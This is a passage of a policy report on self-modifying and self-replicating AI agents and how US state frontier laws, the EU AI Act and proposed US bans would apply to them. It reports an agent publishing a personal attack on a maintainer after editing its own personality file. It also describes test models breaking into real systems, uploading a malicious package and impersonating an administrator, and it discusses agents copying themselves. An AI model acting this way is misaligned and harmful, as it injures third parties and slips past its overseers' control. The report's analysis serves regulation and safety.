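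The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator as calling the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, with very little supervision. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but did not protect other people's reputations. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Typical instructions were "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and its GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

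The agent's personality came from a file named SOUL.md, which it could edit. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", and ended with an instruction for the agent to update it as it learned who it was. OpenClaw's standard version also includes an instruction for agents to edit this file. The agent could therefore have made itself more combative. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, although the file included an instruction to inform the user of any change. But some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, and nobody has published a history of the file's edits.

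Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break, and it researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand, which is one sign that it acted on its own. But the operator is anonymous, and no one can check their account of what happened. Their statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently missing a "not". Shambaugh thinks the most likely story combines lines from the operator with some edits by the agent. This is therefore a plausible but unproven case of harm from self-modification.

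Automaton creates a file with the same name and purpose, and its agents also write to strangers. Automaton's rule against harming people psychologically would forbid such an attack, but MJ Rathbun made its attack even though its file had a rule not to "be an asshole".

### The large companies' incidents

Agents at the large companies have broken into far more systems. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes the three break-ins that the review found. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet.

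In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach a fictional company, so it found and compromised a real website with the same name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, although it stopped when it recognised that a cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise. The two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. These models lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds for the public, which it says would have blocked the attacks.

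*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a Cyrillic lookalike. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it obscures the causes. The Anthropic incidents support this, since they began with an open network connection and an instruction to hack something. None of the reported causes was an agent rewriting its own code.

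The number of these cases doesn't show that hobby agents are safer. Anthropic keeps logs and has staff who can search them, which it decided to do after another company's disclosure. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, an owner who had run an agent 1,000 times would have about a 2% chance of seeing one. Most hobby agents aren't told to hack anything, so their rate of break-ins is probably lower. But few owners would search their logs, and some have reasons not to publish what they find. The attack on Shambaugh became public because the victim wrote about it.

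### How strong the evidence is for each danger

The evidence of runaway improvement in independent projects is weak. Such improvement would require each change an agent makes to itself to make it better at making the next. Hyperagents showed some of this over a short series of changes, but nobody has shown that the gains accelerate. The loops are also incomplete. The DGM doesn't retrain its own model, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work partly because of the computing required, and in SIA the model that chooses the changes stays the same. Scribner notes that recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous in itself, and that the fear concerns capable agents without human control.

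The evidence for uncontrolled spread is stronger. Several laboratories have shown agents copying themselves between machines, but only on networks that researchers set up, and with instructions to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish between people who release such an agent and an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. Spread on an agent's own initiative is less likely for now, because the most capable models would first have to steal or recreate their weights and find suitable hardware. This could change quickly. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. However, *The Closing Window* points out that some agents could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

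The evidence is strongest for ordinary accidents and misuse, because they have already happened outside the laboratory. The known damage is modest compared with what people fear from the other two risks, but causing it takes no breakthrough. Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters to victims whether MJ Rathbun acted alone, since such personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The precautions are fairly simple. An operator can give an agent accounts that can draft posts and messages to strangers but not publish or send them, and keep the password for publishing somewhere the agent can't reach.

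## US state frontier laws and White House commitments

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for advanced AI, and six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The duties apply almost entirely to companies that train very large models, including those that make the models used by agents like Ouroboros and yoyo. They rarely apply to people who run or modify these agents.

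Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the states' similar rules have become a national standard in practice because the leading developers operate in all three.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learned from a broad set of data and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power to do so. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year,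 counting its affiliates.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definitions. The state senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two numbers but words its definition of a frontier developer slightly differently. In all three states, it makes no difference whether a system can modify or copy itself.

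Every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, and to report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The other main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
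| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The deadline is 24 hours in all three states if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's law already applies. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later.

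These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company below the revenue limit that trains a frontier model has duties but faces no fine for ignoring them. A well-funded start-up could plausibly be in this position. The 28 million H100 hours needed for 10^26 operations would cost $56 million at $2 an hour, and such a start-up could pay several times that before it had sold anything.

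### Three cases

A hobbyist who runs yoyo or Automaton on a hosted model trains nothing, so none of the three laws treats them as a frontier developer, however capable the model is and however much the agent rewrites its code. Model fees, such as Hope's $110,600, don't change this because they pay for using models, not for training one.

The second case is a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model. A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a model is:

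operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 operations

This is about 1/600,000 of the threshold. It equals 45 hours on one H100 at full speed, which would cost less than $100 at the same rental price. The group would have to train this model on about 617 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

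The third case is a company that trains a very large model and publishes the weights. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 50 trillion tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes the company a frontier developer. All three laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so the company has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. If its revenue is above $500 million, it also needs a safety framework.

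The company's duties are harder to carry out after such a release. It must report incidents it discovers, but may never hear about one on a stranger's server. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no office or assets in the United States, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### Does the original training count against a later modifier?

The second case is less clear if the group fine-tunes the very large model from the third case. The group still does only a tiny share of the computing, but the model it starts from is already over the threshold.

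The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both treat this as a running total. On that interpretation, the group's version could be a frontier model in its own right.

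That doesn't make the group a frontier developer. In California and New York, the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the group has used only a tiny fraction of that amount. A state attorney general could reply that the threshold includes the original training run, so the group inherits that computing along with the weights. But "has used" doesn't naturally describe computing power that someone else used, and this reading would also conflict with SB 53's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

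The Illinois wording is less clear. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the phrase about what that person has used. An earlier draft, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, addressed modifiers directly. It relieved the original developer of responsibility for versions that unaffiliated people made, and made those people frontier developers if they met the definition with respect to their own versions.

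Two days later, Edly-Allen filed another amendment that deleted both sentences. The second sentence covered modifiers who met the definition but left open whether the original computing helped them meet it, so its deletion doesn't show which reading the legislature preferred. Deleting the first sentence may matter more, because it leaves unclear whether a company has to report an incident involving a stranger's modified copy of its model.

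SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a more explicit rule for fine-tuning. According to the State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The group in the second case would have been about 185,000 times below that threshold. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

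This uncertainty creates a gap for larger companies. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The second company has to publish a transparency report for the finished model and report its incidents if inherited computing counts. If only a developer's own computing counts, nobody has to, because neither company has used 10^26 operations itself.

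Even on the stricter reading, a small group would have few duties and face no fine. If it released its version, it would have to publish a transparency report, a page with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the group. It would also have to report critical incidents. An agent that retrains a model only for its owner's use, like the one in Irregular's experiment, might not trigger the transparency report requirement, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party.

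### What the laws do reach

A self-modifying agent that runs on Claude or GPT depends on a company that is almost certainly a large frontier developer. That company must describe in its framework how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles risks from its own internal use of the models. The requirement on internal use is the closest the laws come to addressing recursive self-improvement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists recursive self-improvement among the new challenges California still has to respond to, but it discusses AI that fully automates AI research, not a hobbyist's agent.

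The supplier also has to report critical safety incidents that involve its model, even if someone else built the harness. If an Automaton running on Claude escaped its owner's control, disabled a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death, Anthropic would have to report the incident after discovering it. These laws would not require the agent's owner to report it. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", but the model determines an agent's actions, so this exception would seldom apply.

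The definition of an incident is narrow, however. It covers four things:

- access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one event
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

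MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh meets none of these criteria, and neither do the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, as the company described them. An agent could copy itself to hundreds of computers without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion.

California, New York and Illinois must also accept incident reports from the public, including victims. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

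### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government relies on voluntary measures. President Trump signed an order in June that set a 1 August deadline for a framework to test advanced models, and officials met it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They explained the framework to company executives on 4 August.

The White House framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from US companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). People familiar with the plan expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Under the framework, a company can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington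 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

This testing could help with agents that use the newest hosted models, because if it led a company to strengthen a model's refusals before release, the change would affect every harness that called the model. But testers examine the model before anyone has built a harness for it, so they can miss abilities that a harness like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would bring out. The framework also leaves out the models that have copied themselves in experiments, because they are open-weight.

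On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that Elon Musk attended for SpaceX, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

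The signatories promised four layers of oversight for their most advanced models, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding", so it has no legal force for now, although the White House is considering giving it some.

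The White House and leading AI companies also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as largely a step forward but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

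Neither document suits an independent project. yoyo has no board to supervise it, and an outside audit would probably cost far more than the $200 a month spent on its sessions. Audits of Anthropic or OpenAI could still make the models behind such projects safer.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

The main argument for computing thresholds is that they spare people who could never afford to comply. A rule based on a model's abilities could force a group that spent $100 on fine-tuning to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon, at far greater cost. Developers can also estimate how much computing they will use before training starts, but they can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider practical questions when it reviews the definitions each year, such as how simple they are and whether outsiders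 can verify them.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August, argues that the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration adopted it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so rules meant for a few exceptional systems could soon cover many ordinary ones.

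The threshold also misses capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, passes on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

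The replication experiments support this criticism. Training Qwen3.6-27B on as many as 40 trillion tokens would have taken only 6.5 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, so training it on the same amount of data would have taken even fewer operations. The laws almost certainly do not cover either model, although both have broken into other machines and copied themselves there.

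California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a regularly updated federal definition based on dangerous abilities. This would be better at covering small, dangerous models. It would still miss most of the projects in this report if the duties continued to fall on whoever trains the model, because the projects' owners run models but don't train them.

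### How open-source developers changed a California law

Open-source developers have already persuaded California to adjust rules written with large companies in mind. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a dispute over the state's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. This is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for merely contributing code to a larger program.

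Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving people in the affected states. Legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856, which limits the duties to complete consumer products and excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

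If a future AI law copied this exclusion, it would protect the developers of Ouroboros and SIA, who use the MIT licence. Slater, however, argues that duties should depend on what a person knows and controls, not that open-source software should always be exempt. yoyo's developer has little control over a stranger's copy but can stop the original at any time. MJ Rathbun's operator had far more control over that agent than OpenClaw's developers did. By Slater's standard, a duty to supervise an agent or report its accidents should fall mainly on the person running it, whatever licence the code has.

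## The EU AI Act and its open-source exemptions

The European Union's AI Act can apply to someone who only builds or runs an agent, whereas the US state laws almost never do. The Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers people outside the EU if they offer an AI system there or if people there use its output, so it could apply to Hope, the Ouroboros agent that answers messages from the public. The Act exempts much open-source software, but an agent that talks to strangers can easily lose the exemption.

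### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can affect the world. Under this definition, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so an agent that rewrites itself is still an AI system.

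A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest counting a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. A model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech, for example, doesn't count.

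The Act doesn't define "agent". In its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission writes that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. It calls its views on agents preliminary.

The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can apply to different parties. If Ouroboros runs on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model, and whoever offers the agent to others may be the provider of the system. Because an edit to the harness changes only the system, yoyo's developer doesn't take on a model provider's duties, however much of its own code yoyo rewrites.

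### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The exemption doesn't cover a system that someone puts on the market or into service:

- as a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants
- for a practice that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation
- as a system that falls under the transparency rules in Article 50

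Article 50 matters most for these projects. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. Ouroboros chats with people over Telegram and email, so a public version would probably fall under Article 50. The law firm Orrick calls the open-source exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024), and inno3's *Open Source and AI* argues that it is largely a formality. These assessments seem right for chatbots, but an agent that only edits code for its owner could keep the exemption.

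The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 2(12) unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But it added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December these bans have also applied to open-source systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. They would rarely affect a coding agent unless it added an image generator to itself.

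A separate exemption covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments probably qualify. Hope is a harder case because, although its developers publish research about it, it has also handled more than 222,000 messages from the public.

Open-weight models have their own, narrower exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights must be public. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify. The exemption removes some duties and leaves others:

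| Duty of the model's provider | Open model | Other model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

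The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Even this lower threshold might not cover the models that have copied themselves in experiments. Qwen3.6-27B, one of these models, would reach it only if it had been trained on about 62 trillion tokens.

The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Evidence that a small model can break into other machines and replicate could therefore support a designation, although it may still fall well short of the most advanced models.

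### Whether money ends an exemption

Developers can lose the open-source exemptions by making money from their software. The Act's Recital 103, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the law, excludes components that people sell or monetise in other ways, such as through paid support or a paid platform. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation, and there is an exception for transactions between very small businesses.

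The Commission interprets this fairly generously in its guidelines on models. Providers may sell optional support and premium versions as long as the model itself stays free and usable. Charging for a service that the model needs in order to work counts as monetisation.

If the same distinction applies to agents, yoyo's donations shouldn't matter, because people who give nothing get the same code. Automaton's case is more doubtful because, although its code is free, the standard set-up depends on servers and models that Conway sells. Conway could argue that owners can run the program on their own computers or connect it to other services.

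Selling an agent's work doesn't obviously monetise its software, since someone who pays an Automaton for an article is buying the article, not the harness. But the sale can affect whether the agent's owner has duties under the Act. The Act places none on people who merely use an AI system in "a purely personal non-professional activity", and running an agent to make a profit is hard to describe that way.

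Losing an exemption doesn't make an agent high-risk. The owner or developer then has to follow the Act's ordinary rules, which place few requirements on low-risk systems.

### Two hobbyists in Berlin

A hobbyist in Berlin who publishes a fork of Ouroboros under the MIT licence and takes no money for it almost certainly has no duties under the Act in practice. The fork can chat, but the Article 50 exception to the open-source exemption applies only if someone puts the system on the market or into service. The Act defines supply on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and an unpaid upload by a hobbyist probably isn't commercial. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, but a hobbyist who runs the fork at home already knows that it is an AI.

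A second hobbyist runs the same fork as a Telegram bot that answers strangers' questions for €5 a month. This hobbyist offers the bot commercially under their own name, so they are probably its provider, and the open-source licence no longer exempts them. The bot must disclose that it is an AI, and its text must carry a machine-readable mark. Under the Omnibus, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the delay didn't apply to disclosure. Both duties now apply to old and new bots.

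The agent could delete the disclosure while editing its own code, and the owner would still be responsible. A simple precaution is to put the disclosure in the bot's Telegram profile and not give the agent the password for changing it.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the bot brings in €20,000 a year and the owner has no other business, the maximum is €600.

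A German authority would supervise the bot. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group provides both, with some exceptions. That could cover Anthropic's own coding agent, but not an unrelated developer's harness that calls Claude.

If the second hobbyist offered the bot to employers for screening job applicants, the much stricter high-risk rules would apply, although the Omnibus has postponed them for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These rules require the provider to assess the system before offering it. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it affects whether the system meets the requirements. Hope averaged nearly seven self-modification commits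 a day, and it is hard to plan for changes before they are written, so the owner would probably have to switch evolution off.

### An agent that retrains its model

An agent that changes its weights raises a different question, because its owner could become the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they use this test:

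computing used for the modification > 1/3 × computing used to train the original model

If the owner doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose an agent retrains a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens every night, which takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations. If the original training used 40 trillion tokens, each session uses about 1/13,000 of the limit. Even if the sessions were added together, the agent would need more than 36 years to reach it. If the owner couldn't estimate the computing used in the original training, the lower limit would apply, and the agent would reach it after about 206 nights. But the guidelines refer to "the modification"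 and don't specify whether to add up a series of small modifications, which is how a self-modifying agent would normally change.

The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fan and colleagues' model improved itself with an edit that took almost no computing to apply. The guidelines count only operations that contribute directly to updating such a model's weights, so the hours of testing that led to the edit probably wouldn't count. Retraining that removes a model's refusals can also take little computing.

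The Commission could argue that such an edit significantly changes the model's systemic risk, since the one-third test is only an indication. Its FAQ weakens this argument by presenting the test as the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

Under the one-third test, a small group that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model doesn't inherit the original developer's duties. The US state laws leave open whether such a group would inherit them. A group that exceeds the one-third limit has duties only for its own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the group has to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties for such models.

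Keeping the new weights private doesn't always avoid the Act's obligations. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a legal argument published by Lawfare, makes a similar point about unreleased models and connects it with recursive self-improvement inside AI companies. Most small owners would still be far below the one-third limit.

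### Who is the provider when the agent wrote the code?

A provider is a person, company or other body, such as a public authority, that develops an AI system or has it developed, and then offers it or puts it into service under its own name. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a provider. A provider doesn't need to have written any code. A company that hires contractors to build a system is still its provider, and the same reasoning should apply to an owner whose agent does the programming. On this reading, the fact that Hope wrote 94.2% of its own commits doesn't affect who its provider is.

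The Act's definition of a provider works best when a person has chosen to offer the system, so it is harder to apply to Automaton's child agents, which a parent agent can start without asking anyone. If a child sells a service to people in Germany, the most natural candidate for provider is the parent's owner, who set up and funded an agent that is meant to copy itself. But the owner may not know that this child exists, and the child may not use the owner's name. Conway Research wrote the original harness but didn't decide what the child would sell.

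Self-modification can also change a system's "intended purpose" under the Act, which depends partly on the provider's instructions and promotional material. Agents like Ouroboros and yoyo can edit their own documentation. If an agent added "screens job applicants" to its public description, a regulator might treat hiring as an intended use. The owner could reply that they never approved the text, but keeping the description where the agent can't edit it would be safer.

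### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. To show that they comply, they can follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies.

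AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes.

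The Code covers harnesses built by third parties only indirectly, through the model company's duties, and places no obligations on the people who build them. The company has to consider how autonomously its model can act and what tools it may have, so it can't assess the model only as a chatbot. This duty lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, so if a public harness turned out to make Claude much better at replicating, Anthropic would have reason to update its assessment.

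The Commission's guidelines also cover a broader range of incidents than the US state laws, which mostly require death, injury or enormous damage. The AI Office considers a serious cybersecurity breach reportable if it involves a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights, even if nobody is hurt. An Automaton that copies only its harness moves no weights, so its copying alone wouldn't count. The developer of an open-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold would have no duty under these rules to report the model copying itself.

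Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that legal experts question how far these powers extend, after Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had accessed real systems during tests. Withdrawing a hosted model from the EU would affect every harness there that relies on it, but existing copies of an open-weight model would keep running after official downloads stopped.

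## Proposals to ban or monitor self-improving AI

The US state laws and the EU AI Act mostly assign duties according to how much computing power went into a model or what a system is used for. Several newer proposals treat self-improvement itself as the danger. None is in force, and whether they would cover a project like Ouroboros often depends on a single word in the text.

### The Beijing red line

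In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a non-binding list of limits for AI development. The first limit in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that an AI system should not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

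Read literally, the proposal would cover most of the projects, because it applies to any AI "system", including a harness, however small or cheap. yoyo edits its code in sessions eight hours apart, Hope has committed more than a thousand changes to itself, and an Automaton can both edit its own code and start copies of itself. Nobody has to approve the individual changes.

The owners could reply that they approved everything when they started the agent. If that is enough, the red line forbids very little, because a person starts almost every agent. The word "assistance" suggests a stricter reading, in which a person takes part in each change. Even then, an owner who approved seven commits a day without reading them would arguably comply.

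The words "be able to" are even stricter, because they cover what a system could do. An ordinary coding agent with permission to edit its own files would fall under this wording even if it never edited them. The word "improve" is more lenient, because yoyo's developer could argue that the agent changes itself constantly but that nobody has shown it improves.

### Two proposed bans

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that, without human direction, alter their basic goals, containment or shutdown controls. The bans would last until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity.

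That agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. Employees who disable safeguards could face criminal penalties, as could those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Khanna hadn't published the text at that point, and there is no sign that he has formally introduced the bill since, so the wording could still change.

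Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). None of the independent projects comes close to meeting either definition. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules.

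A separate ban on "precursor" traits could cover a hobbyist. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, says the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that another is a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

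Agentity, the Python file that gives itself a weather tool, modifies its own functions. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough, because self-modification is on the list. The owner could reply that a weather tool can't lead to superintelligence, and US courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But few hobbyists would want to test that defence, because the penalties reach 20 years in prison in some cases and apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

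Reason mainly objects that the ban would also cover the leading companies' current models. When they announced the bill, Sanders and Casar themselves said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They may well intend the ban to cover these models, but that is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

An earlier version, described in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader in another way because it included systems that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Such a test could make the owner of a downloaded model responsible for abilities that a better harness would bring out.

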